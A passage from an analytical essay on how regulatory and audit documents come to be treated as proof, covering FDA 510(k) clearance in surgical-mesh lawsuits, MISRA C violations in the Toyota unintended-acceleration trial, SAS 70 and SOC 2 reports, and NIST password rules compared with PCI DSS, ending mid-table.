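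The new guidance may have more effect than the 2003 correction because the binding rule has changed as well. Since February 2026 the device regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires validation effort to be proportionate to the risk. A quality manager who wants to test less can now cite the law. But according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA did not adopt suggestions to align the guidance more closely with similar documents, or address some concerns about validating particular kinds of software.

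Drug companies have already shown interest in using the guidance. Two people at the 2022 webinar asked whether the approach applied to making medicines, which comes under a different regulation. An official responded to the first question by describing the draft's scope and inviting comments, but didn't say yes or no. The FDA's drug centre was consulted on the final text, but the recommendations still cover only medical devices. A drug company that follows them will be using the guidance outside its scope. That may be sensible, since a factory's spreadsheet works in much the same way whether the factory makes drugs or devices.

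## Device clearance and coding rules as evidence in court

Drug and device makers kept large validation files mainly for inspectors, who know the rules and have seen other factories. Jurors hear about a technical document for the first time in court, usually from experts paid by one side, and then have to decide what it proves. Makers of surgical mesh have wanted to tell jurors that the FDA cleared their products. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the plaintiffs' experts told jurors how often Toyota's software broke a set of voluntary programming rules.

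### What clearance compares

Since 1976, a new medical device has gone by default into Class III, the category for the riskiest devices. Its maker then needs *premarket approval* and must give the FDA evidence, including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. The maker can avoid this by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law.

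The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Elizabeth Hrymoc v. Ethicon, Inc* (2023) sets out the test for 510(k) clearance. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In 2017 the FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way, 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved. According to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, the FDA once spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval but finished the average 510(k) review within 20 hours.

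Chains form because the FDA can accept a predicate that it cleared by comparison with an older device. In January 2009, C.R. Bard got clearance for the Avaulta Solo, a mesh that surgeons implant to support pelvic organs that have slipped out of place (prolapse). Its predicate was an earlier Avaulta mesh, cleared in 2007. The FDA had been clearing mesh for prolapse since 1992 under a category it created for general surgical mesh, the kind used to repair hernias. It cleared more than a hundred such products before moving them to Class III in 2016.

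Small differences can add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of patients have a serious complication with the first device, and that each new device's rate is 1.05 times its predicate's. The tenth successor then has a rate of 4% × 1.05¹⁰, or about 6.5%. The law does not allow a new device to be less safe than its predicate, but a reviewer comparing designs is unlikely to notice a rise from 4% to 4.2%. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to detect that rise reliably. It would need only about 1,250 in each group to detect the difference between the first device and the tenth successor, but the test does not require that comparison.

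### "Focused on equivalence, not safety"

Lora Lohr sued Medtronic under Florida law after her pacemaker failed, and Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device overrode her claims. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let her negligence claim go ahead, partly because the clearance process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had found only that the pacemaker was no more dangerous than an older one, which might itself have been dangerous. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that premarket approval does block such claims.

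The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reached a similar conclusion in July 2011, after the FDA asked it to review the clearance process. Its committee found that, with some exceptions, clearance was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness, and that it could not be turned into a process that did. The committee recommended replacing clearance with a new system that would also follow devices after they went on sale, but it did not conclude that the devices already in use were generally unsafe.

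The FDA refused to abolish the process, but Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the same day that the agency was open to other improvements. In 2018 it considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. The list would have made chains of predicates easier to see while still allowing them.

Lawyers for device makers think the 1996 description is out of date. On a blog for defence lawyers, Bexis (2017) suggested that it was true of the 1980s at best, and noted that the justices had taken part of it from a law review article that favoured plaintiffs. *Classification When Equivalence Means Safety*, an article by the law firm Butler Snow, calls it "dictum", a remark that does not bind later courts. The firm argues that the FDA has since used expert panels to classify types of device. If the agency has decided what controls make a type of device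 reasonably safe, equivalence to that type is better evidence of safety than equivalence to a product that was merely on sale in 1975.

The strength of this argument depends on how carefully the FDA examined the device type and whether the new product really belongs to it. The agency classified surgical mesh in 1988, before it had accepted any mesh for prolapse as that type of device.

The defence lawyers also have a point about how courts have used *Lohr*. The justices were deciding whether federal law blocked a lawsuit, but judges later relied on the justices' description of clearance to decide whether jurors should hear about clearance at all.

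### What jurors may hear about clearance

Bard lost a large verdict in New Jersey after the trial judge barred all mention of FDA clearance. Mary McGinnis had needed numerous operations to remove two Bard meshes and repair the damage. In 2018 a jury awarded her and her husband about $68 million, including $35 million in punitive damages. Their lawyers told the jurors 12 times in opening statements and more than 16 times in closing that Bard had run no clinical trials. Because of the judge's ruling, Bard could not reply that the FDA had not required any.

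Two federal appeals courts had already approved bans of this kind. In 2016 the Fourth Circuit upheld one in another case about a Bard mesh. Bard had been ready to call the FDA's review "thorough" and "robust" and to present clearance as a finding of safety. The court thought this would mislead jurors and divert the trial into a dispute about how the FDA works. Under an FDA regulation, a company that suggests clearance amounts to official approval is misbranding its device. The Eleventh Circuit ruled the same way in 2017, even though the plaintiffs had also accused the manufacturer, Boston Scientific, of doing too little testing.

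A federal trial judge in Arizona disagreed in 2018, in lawsuits over Bard's blood-clot filters. He admitted the clearance as one "piece of the evidentiary puzzle", but barred Bard from calling it approval and let the plaintiffs explain that it was only a comparison. A New Jersey appeals court took a similar approach in 2021, ordering new trials for McGinnis and in a case against Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company. New Jersey Courts' *Elizabeth Hrymoc et al. vs. Ethicon, Inc. et al* lists safeguards the trial judges could use, such as time limits and a ban on misleading visual aids. The Ethicon case then settled.

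In the McGinnis case, the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the federal appeals courts in 2023 that evidence of clearance should generally be excluded, because clearance does not establish safety. But it made an exception for cases where plaintiffs argue that a company was unreasonable not to run clinical trials. At a new trial, the judge would tell jurors to use the clearance only to understand why Bard had not run clinical trials. Two of the judges would have gone further and ordinarily admitted clearance whenever the FDA had classified the type of device, which is close to Butler Snow's position. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still presents McGinnis as a leading decision.

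The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because appeal courts give trial judges a lot of freedom to decide what evidence to admit. The federal courts decided only that a judge could reasonably exclude evidence of clearance. Even so, the New Jersey court accepted the plaintiffs' argument that, because of the testing issue, excluding all such evidence was unfair, while the Eleventh Circuit was not persuaded by a similar argument.

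New Jersey's solution seems the best of these because jurors learn exactly what the clearance can prove. But it relies on them not to treat "cleared by the FDA" as an endorsement. Clearance can also hurt the company that offers it as evidence. The Fourth Circuit remarked that Bard had chosen the less demanding route to market, which might support punitive damages.

### Tugboats without radios

In both the mesh cases and the Toyota case, jurors had to judge whether a company had been careful enough. American courts have long let jurors compare a company with the rest of its industry, but *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) set the classic limit on that comparison. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off the New Jersey coast, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver that could have picked up the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, so the owner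 had followed the custom of the trade. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must have the final word on what care requires.

Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. Courts treat voluntary technical standards in much the same way, so a company can lose despite following one, or win without following it by showing that it did something as good. Some statutes explicitly make compliance with standards a factor. Under North Carolina's product liability law, which governed the McGinnis trial, jurors had to consider whether a design met "any applicable government standard". The New Jersey judges decided that clearance was not such a standard because it did not specify how Bard should design a mesh.

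A written standard is especially useful to a plaintiff when the whole industry may be falling short of it. During the Toyota trial, the company's lawyer asked Philip Koopman, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, whether any other carmaker had used a particular safety design in 2005. Koopman did not know of one, but said the industry's own guidelines would have required it.

### 81,514 violations

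On 20 September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry crashed as it came off a highway near Eufaula, Oklahoma. Bookout was injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle. Toyota's lawyers suggested that Bookout might have pressed the wrong pedal.

The guidelines came from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, or MISRA. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two documents. A thick one from the mid-1990s explains how to design safe vehicle software, while a thinner one, MISRA C, covers only how to use the C programming language safely. The first edition of MISRA C, from 1998, had 127 rules.

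Many of the rules forbid code that is legal in C but easy to get wrong. For example, "a == b" checks whether two values are equal, while "a = b" replaces the first value with the second. A programmer who leaves out one equals sign in a test can change a value by accident, so rule 35 forbids "a = b" in tests. Toyota had not broken this rule. Programmers may depart from a rule if they write down why. Koopman said that the accepted number of violations was zero, since a documented exception would not count as one.

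Neither document was compulsory. Koopman described the thick one as guidelines that "some manufacturers decided to follow", and told the jury that Toyota could have used something comparable instead. Still, people in the courtroom sometimes treated standards as law. When the lawyers argued over a newer automotive standard that had existed only as a draft in 2005, Toyota's lawyer objected that a draft of a law is not a law.

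The federal road safety agency had earlier asked NASA to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA checked the code against 35 of the rules and found 7,134 violations. The plaintiffs' software expert, who spent about 18 months with the code, later checked it against the whole 2004 edition and found 81,514. The longer list explains only part of the difference, because NASA found about 200 violations per rule and the expert found about 600. Either the extra rules must have been easier to break, or the expert's tools were stricter.

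Michael Barr made the later count in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony. According to Barr, Toyota publicly said from 2002 to 2004 that it followed MISRA C. A Toyota engineer, Satoshi Ishii, testified that the company's own coding standard overlapped with about half of the MISRA C rules. Barr found only 11 of them in that standard, and Toyota's code broke five of those. (Koopman told the jury that Toyota followed "maybe 11 percent" of the rules, which may be a garbled version of the same figure.) Barr also found violations of at least 32% of Toyota's internal coding rules.

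Toyota's violations of its own coding rules were probably more damaging than the total number of MISRA C violations, because Toyota could say that MISRA C was optional but could hardly say that about its own rules. Plaintiffs now similarly cite AI developers' safety statements against them.

### From broken rules to one crash

Koopman used the number of violations to estimate the number of defects. A Toyota employee had written that every 30 violations came with an average of three minor bugs and one major bug. Dividing the 81,514 violations by 30 gives 2,717 major bugs. Koopman said this was not an exact count, "but it is not ten". Soon after the trial, Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety research firm, called the ratio an "industry metric" that accompanied the MISRA rules. The ratio was one employee's finding, and other companies' code might have given a different one.

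There is some reason to doubt it would hold elsewhere. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), the software researchers Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen compared violations of MISRA C with known faults in an industrial project and found that only a minority of the rules they tested were good at predicting where the faults were. They also warned that rewriting working code to satisfy a rule can introduce new faults. In the total of 81,514 violations, a harmless unused variable counts the same as a violation that could stop the throttle software.

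Some individual violations were much better evidence because they pointed to a specific way the car could go wrong. Toyota's code used recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself. MISRA C forbids this because it can use up the memory set aside for temporary data and overwrite something important. Barr calculated that the code could fill 94% of that memory even before counting the recursion, while Toyota had told NASA 41%. MISRA C also forbids ignoring error codes, and Toyota's code discarded most of those from its operating system.

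The plaintiffs' most important evidence concerned memory corruption and did not depend on MISRA C. Koopman testified that stray particles and electrical faults corrupt computer memory even when the software is perfect. Using general figures from research, he estimated 31 to 314 dangerous faults a year in 430,000 cars driven an hour a day. He accepted that Toyota's safety systems would catch some of them. Barr found that a single flipped bit could shut down one of the 24 tasks running in the engine computer. One task, which he called Task X, controlled the throttle and ran many of the safety checks meant to catch throttle faults.

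Vehicle tests supported this. With Task X dead, one car accelerated from a set speed of 68 mph to more than 90, and no safety system acted for 30 seconds. Toyota's lawyer pointed out that in the tests the throttle closed almost at once when the driver braked. But if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task died, the system would not respond until the driver lifted it off completely, which few people would think to do in an emergency.

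The experts still had to connect the software to this crash. The number of violations could not do that, because every car with the same software had the same violations, and nearly all of them were driven without crashing that day. But the violations could make a software failure a more plausible cause. Suppose jurors start by thinking that software causes 2% of such crashes, or odds of 1 to 49, and then find the evidence from the scene 20 times more likely if the software failed than if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The odds become 20 to 49, or about 29%, and the plaintiffs lose. If evidence of bad code had first persuaded the jurors to start at 10%, or 1 to 9, the same evidence from the scene would give odds of 20 to 9, or about 69%. These figures are invented, but they show how a violation count could greatly affect the outcome and still be far from enough without evidence about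 the crash itself.

Koopman gave no opinion on whether software had probably caused the crash, but Barr did, concluding that Task X had more likely than not died without the car detecting it. He reasoned that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed, that a witness described an alert driver using the brakes, that photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and that inspectors had found no mechanical fault. He could not identify the exact bug with certainty because restarting the car erased the evidence. Toyota's lawyer instead used the clean inspections to argue that nothing had been wrong with the engine or brakes.

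The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $1.5 million for each victim, as Barr reported in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Barr wrote that the jury had accepted the software defects as the cause, but the verdict does not show how much the 81,514 violations contributed.

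People cited NASA's report on Toyota's software as proof that the software was safe, but NASA had said only that it could not find a defect that explained the complaints. It had not seen the code for a second chip that monitored the main one. Koopman (2014) added that NASA had wrongly said that the 2005 Camry had error-correcting memory, apparently because Toyota had told it so.

### When judges accept the paperwork

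The judges in the mesh cases were wary of treating clearance as proof of safety. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, found judges less cautious in employment cases. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it in detail, employers created anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the normal way to comply. Judges then began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without checking whether they worked. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the law takes its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

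Edelman and four colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal decisions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to such structures more often over time. In 1998 the Supreme Court made some of this deference law. If the employee had not been sacked or demoted, an employer sued over a supervisor's harassment could now defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. In practice, a written policy became an important part of that defence.

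Published opinions leave out the many disputes that settle, and some judges may have relied on a complaint procedure because it worked. But Edelman's team also found that judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the case turned on something they could not observe directly, such as whether an employer treated people fairly. This may help explain the mesh rulings. A worker suing alone often has few resources, while more than 100,000 mesh cases gave specialist lawyers good reason to learn what the FDA had and had not examined, and those lawyers could show a jury the injuries.

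## The accountants' report that became a security certificate

A company that pays another firm to run its payroll or store its data can rarely inspect that firm's computers, so it asks for a report by someone who has inspected them. For years many American companies asked for a SAS 70 report, which accountants had designed to help them audit financial statements. In 2011 their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), introduced SOC 2, a report that does cover security, but buyers often misread it too.

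### One auditor relying on another

When a retailer hires an outside firm to calculate wages, the reliability of the wage bill in the retailer's accounts depends on that firm's controls, such as a rule that only two managers can change a pay rate. The retailer's auditor needs to know whether those controls work, but a payroll firm with 500 customers could not easily host 500 auditors. Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) let one auditor examine the payroll firm and write a report for all the others. Auditors on both sides had used it for guidance since 1992, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010). The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies, calls the auditor who examines the payroll firm the *service auditor* and the retailer's auditor the *user auditor* in *AS 2601*.

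A SAS 70 report contained the payroll firm's description of its controls and the service auditor's opinion of them. For a Type I report, the auditor judged whether the controls, as described, were good enough to meet stated objectives. For a Type II report, the auditor also tested whether they worked in practice.

SAS 70 did not require a firm to have any particular controls. Management chose which controls the auditor would examine and could miss a critical one, as ISACA, a professional body for people who audit computer systems, pointed out in *Understanding the New SOC Reports*. Analysts at Securosis wrote in *SAS 70 Has Nothing To Do With Security* that a firm could document a single control and get a report confirming that it worked as documented. If a data centre's only documented control was that visitors signed a book, the auditor would check whether they had signed it.

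This made some sense, because a payroll firm and a pension administrator affect their customers' accounts in different ways, and one list would not have suited both. The report was also written for another auditor, who could be expected to notice if something important was missing.

### How it became a security credential

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and have an auditor report on them. The Act gave no guidance on outsourced work, so SAS 70 became the usual way to cover it, according to the finance magazine CFO. Many more suppliers then had a report to show. Some computing staff thought the report provided assurance about privacy and security, but ISACA's president, Everett Johnson, told the magazine that it did not.

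Cloud computing companies took SAS 70 further from its original purpose, because much of the data they hold has nothing to do with their customers' financial statements. When Amazon announced that it had passed a SAS 70 audit, Cloudscaling's *Why Amazon's SAS70 is Bogus* criticized the company for being reluctant to give details. Without those details, customers could not know which controls the auditor had examined.

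In 2010 Jay Heiser, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, criticized many cloud providers for treating SAS 70 "as if it were a form of certification", as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy*. Heiser also thought buyers should be suspicious of a vendor who insisted that it was one, according to Firstpost.

The AICPA's texts did not support using SAS 70 this way. ISACA notes that SAS 70 was limited to controls over financial reporting. The AICPA's guide for auditors, *Service Organizations*, likewise dealt with controls that may be part of a customer's own "information system", meaning the system used to produce its accounts. An article in CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, explained that it was therefore inappropriate to use a SAS 70 report to cover a provider's handling of data in general.

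Some accountants thought the criticism had the wrong target. Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* argued that SAS 70 audits worked for their intended purpose, and that misuse and ignorance had caused the false sense of security. That is a fair defense of the standard, but auditors share some of the blame because they could turn work down. Jim Reavis, who ran the Cloud Security Alliance, told CFO that auditors were "complicit to an extent". One auditor said vendors frequently asked him for SAS 70 reports for purposes the reports were not intended to serve.

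### SOC 1 and SOC 2

The AICPA gave its members a suitable product to sell, SOC 2, when it could have told them to refuse such work. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) described growing demand for accountants' reports on subjects other than financial reporting and presented SOC 2 as a new opportunity for the profession.

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. SOC 1 covers financial reporting, and PwC's *Getting the right fit on service organization/provider controls reporting* calls it the "intended direct replacement" for SAS 70. SOC 2 can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

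Unlike SAS 70, SOC 2 has set criteria. An AICPA committee writes them after asking for public comments, and under the institute's standards such criteria are "by definition, considered suitable", as AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) explains. Accountants therefore both write the criteria and do the examinations. But the criteria are broad, and each provider still chooses its own controls to meet them, whereas the payment card industry's standard prescribes many controls in detail.

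### What a clean report covers

The provider's management decides which system the auditor examines and writes the system's description. In Mango Practice's *Mango 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), for example, the company describes one product, its practice management software for accountants. A provider can leave out its other products. It can also exclude suppliers it depends on, such as the company that hosts its servers, if it discloses the exclusion.

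The provider also chooses which subjects the audit covers. The QuesTek (2026) report covers one digital platform and uses only the security criteria. The auditor's task was to give reasonable assurance that QuesTek had met its "service commitments and system requirements", so the auditor was partly checking whether the company kept its own promises.

A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion of the controls' design on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which for QuesTek ran from March 2025 to February 2026. A Type 2 report is much stronger evidence because a company can get its controls in order for one day, but neither type covers what happens after the date or period examined.

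When a control fails a test, the auditor records an *exception*. The report from ANS (2025), a provider of managed computing services, has a section for management's response to exceptions. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if exceptions do not prevent the company from meeting the criteria, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions.

Auditors usually test samples, so they can miss failures too. Suppose 400 people left a company during the year and the company failed to close 20 of their accounts on time. An auditor who checks 25 of the 400 at random has about a 27% chance of finding no failures.

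Suppose a software company sells hospitals Archive, a product that stores patient records. The company then buys a start-up whose product, Dashboard, copies those records into its own database every night and analyses them. Dashboard has separate passwords, and several engineers who left the start-up can still log in. In June 2026 a hospital that wants to buy Dashboard asks for a SOC 2 report and receives a clean one.

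| What the hospital wants to know | What the report covers |
|---|---|
| Is Dashboard secure? | Archive only |
| Will the company use patient data only as it promised? | Security criteria, not privacy |
| Are the controls working now? | January to December 2025 |
| Can former staff still log in? | A sample of former staff with Archive accounts |

Nobody has lied to the hospital. The auditor examined Archive properly, and the first page of the report names it. A careful buyer would notice that the report doesn't cover Dashboard, but a purchasing clerk who only has to record on a form whether the supplier has a SOC 2 report would tick "yes".

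### Did the replacement drift in turn?

SOC 2 fixed the scope drift by making security a proper subject for the report, but the evidence drift continued. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, had to explain that SOC 2 "is not a certification"; critics had said the same of SAS 70. She said a single badge would wrongly imply that every company had done the same things. She also called SOC 2 the "gold standard" and a "market imperative", which helps explain why companies want a badge.

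SOC 2 also shows force drift. The law generally doesn't require a SOC 2 report, but many companies get one because a contract with a business partner requires it. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 when they choose suppliers. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, the compliance company Scytale put up billboards saying that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 "and you don't have it" (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*).

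Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, had offered an explanation for this kind of demand in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits were spreading through British public services and companies, and Power doubted that they worked well enough to explain their popularity. Auditors often could not judge the underlying work, so they examined the organisation's own system for checking it. Organisations responded by building systems that were easy to audit. Power called the resulting audits "rituals of verification", which reassured outsiders that somebody was in control even if few outsiders read the findings.

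SOC 2 is more or less an accountants' report that became a security certificate. An auditor may confirm that every quarter managers reviewed the list of people with access to a database, but not try to break into the database. The full report is restricted to readers who know enough about the provider and its services to understand it, so most people see only the claim that it exists.

One criticism of Power's thesis is that it is hard to test, since a useful audit would reassure people just as a useless one would. A simpler explanation is that buyers may want real information but be unable to tell careful work from careless work. A small company cannot afford to inspect forty suppliers, and it may learn something even from a weak report. If this explanation is right, buyers should reject a bad report once they recognise it, and some do. A savvy business partner will spot a "cookie-cutter"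 report, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. Jeff Cook, an accountant who advises the AICPA on SOC 2, told the magazine that a report the partner rejects is "not worth the paper it's on". Power's account probably fits purchasing clerks better than security specialists.

### Who pays the auditor

The provider chooses and pays the auditor, while its customers rely on the auditor's report. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but investors can read and compare the accounts of every listed company. Few people outside the audit firms can compare two SOC 2 reports. A provider whose customers ask only whether a report exists has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

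Dozens of technology vendors now sell software that collects evidence for SOC 2 examinations. It can save accountants from sorting through screenshots, and the vendors argue that it makes SOC 2 more accessible. But some of them promise results within weeks or even hours and refer customers to accounting firms in their own networks. A firm that depends on those referrals risks losing them if it works slowly or finds too many problems. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some template reports that any five were identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap firms, so O'Brien has an interest in criticizing their reports.

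### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, of selling fake compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claimed to work for one of the company's customers and to have investigated with others after someone leaked a spreadsheet linking to clients' reports. DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without independent checks. The writer also alleged that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

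According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 but eventually accepted $6,000 for a package that included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if all the money had gone toward the test, that would have been only $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company took the offer. It also adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it did not have time to rewrite them, and published a Delve web page listing security measures it did not have. By this account, the company wanted the credential badly enough to overlook its flaws.

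Delve denied the claims. It said it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). It described the allegedly fake evidence as templates. In a reply reported by The American Bazaar, it said customers could use their own auditor or choose one from its network. An auditor's signature does not settle the matter, because the main allegation is that the auditors signed conclusions they had not reached themselves.

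Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud. The management statements at the front of the Mango and ANS reports are almost identical, apart from names and dates, because both follow a standard form. Identical risks, sample sizes and test results at different companies would be much more suspicious.

### The AICPA's response

The AICPA was worried about quick reports before DeepDelver published. Its magazine had printed the accountants' warnings in February. In April, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements*, the AICPA's ethics staff warned members about arrangements that let a software vendor influence an examination's scope or timing, or the auditor's access to evidence.

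In May the AICPA changed its advice on *peer review*, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. A reviewer who looks at one SOC 2 file cannot tell whether the firm produced the same file for every client. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably find that the work did not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to check its completed work. The article does not mention Delve.

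This is a sensible remedy because it gives someone the side-by-side comparison that customers lack. But it only reaches firms enrolled in peer review, and unlicensed people who sign reports are a matter for state authorities. The remedy also doesn't help the hospital that received an honest report on the wrong product.

The AICPA is also revising the criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a draft, published in October 2026, that would add points about AI, including prompt manipulation and the management of training data. If approved, the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. The AI additions are "points of focus", which illustrate the criteria and which auditors don't have to assess one by one. Software vendors could easily turn them into a checklist anyway. In November the AICPA asked for comments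 on new criteria for how providers describe their systems, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. Clearer descriptions might help a buyer notice that Dashboard is missing.

Less than six months after Pawlicki explained that SOC 2 was not a certification, the AICPA announced a certification for AI systems and agents in partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of these systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

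## Password rules and severity scores in security audits

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, leaves firms much less choice over their controls than SOC 2 does. It sets a minimum password length, and a firm fails a scan if its software has a flaw above a certain severity. Auditors had technical guidance to draw on for both subjects, and it ended up as pass-or-fail tests for firms. NIST, the US government's standards institute, had written password advice for federal agencies, and security specialists had designed a score called CVSS to describe software flaws.

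### Who checks a shop that takes cards

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded PCI SSC, the council that writes PCI DSS. Its first scanning guide, *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010), explains who does what. The card brands set the deadlines and fines. An assessor visits the firm and gives an opinion on whether it meets each requirement. The firm also picks a scanning vendor from an approved list. Every quarter, the vendor probes the firm's internet-facing systems for known flaws and decides whether those systems pass.

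The council reviews assessors' reports to see whether they document enough testing, but it does not approve their technical conclusions. This review gives assessors another reason to prefer requirements that are easy to document, such as a 90-day limit.

### How NIST estimated the strength of a password

Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote the agency's best-known password advice in 2003, as an appendix to a guideline on how federal agencies should identify people who log in over a network. NIST published the guideline in 2004. A lightly corrected edition, *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006), states that other organisations may use it voluntarily.

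The appendix dealt with an attacker who knows a user's name and keeps trying passwords on the login page. For the stricter of the two levels that allowed passwords alone, the attacker's chance of success over the password's life could not exceed 1 in 2¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. To check this, an agency had to estimate how hard its users' passwords were to guess. The appendix measured that difficulty in bits. A password with *k* bits is about as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2*ᵏ* possibilities.

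People don't pick at random, so Burr and colleagues borrowed the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimates of how predictable English text is. They gave the first character 4 bits and each of the next seven 2 bits. They added 6 bits if the system demanded capitals and symbols, and up to 6 more if it rejected common words. For an eight-character password under both rules:

4 + (7 × 2) + 6 + 6 = 30 bits

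The agency could then allow 2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, wrong guesses over the password's life. In one example, the system locked an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses and made users change their passwords every two years. An attacker would get at most 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses, far below the limit.

By the same arithmetic, the user could have kept that password for almost 30 years. Changing it every 90 days would cut the attacker's guesses to 540, but meeting the target did not require this. The appendix contained no 90-day rule, and its examples used changes every two years and every ten. Many people believe that it did contain one, and *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) repeated the claim in Fortune.

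A better argument for frequent changes concerned a different attack. A thief who steals a file of scrambled passwords can test guesses on their own computer, where no account locks, and 2³⁰ is only about a billion guesses. If users have changed their passwords by the time the thief finishes, the recovered passwords no longer work.

Burr and colleagues also predicted most of what went wrong. They wrote that users would satisfy the rules in the easiest way, by putting a capital at the start, a symbol at the end or a "$" in place of an "s". They warned that forcing passwords to look random would be counterproductive because people would write them down. They called their own estimates a "very rough rule of thumb". They wanted agencies to have flexibility, and suggested that a system could accept any password with enough estimated bits of entropy, including a long phrase.

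Few of these warnings reached the people typing the passwords. Administrators and auditors could do little with a warning about how people behave, but an administrator could copy "eight characters, with a capital, a number and a symbol" into a settings page in a minute, and an auditor could check it just as fast.

### Burr's regret and NIST's reversal

"Much of what I did I now regret," Burr, then 72 and retired, told the Wall Street Journal in 2017. He said the advice "just drives people bananas" and that people choose bad passwords whatever you do. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for real data on passwords, found none, and was under pressure to finish. The appendix had noted the lack of data at the time, explaining that system administrators were understandably reluctant to share their users' passwords.

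NIST had rewritten the guideline that June. Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, noted that the new version largely followed advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published in 2015. NIST now wrote that systems "SHOULD NOT" make users change passwords periodically, and should require a change only when there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and that the replacement is often the old password with a number increased.

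In July 2025, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* changed this from "SHOULD NOT" to "SHALL NOT". By NIST's definitions, "SHOULD NOT" discourages something without prohibiting it, while "SHALL NOT" prohibits it for anyone who claims to conform. NIST now also prohibits rules about mixing character types. It requires systems to compare each new password with a list of common and stolen ones. The capitalised words are useful to auditors, who could now mark a firm down for having a rule they used to look for.

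PCI DSS has moved more slowly, as the current texts show.

| | NIST, 2025 | PCI DSS 4.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length without a second login factor | 15 characters | 12 characters, or 8 if the system cannot handle 12 |
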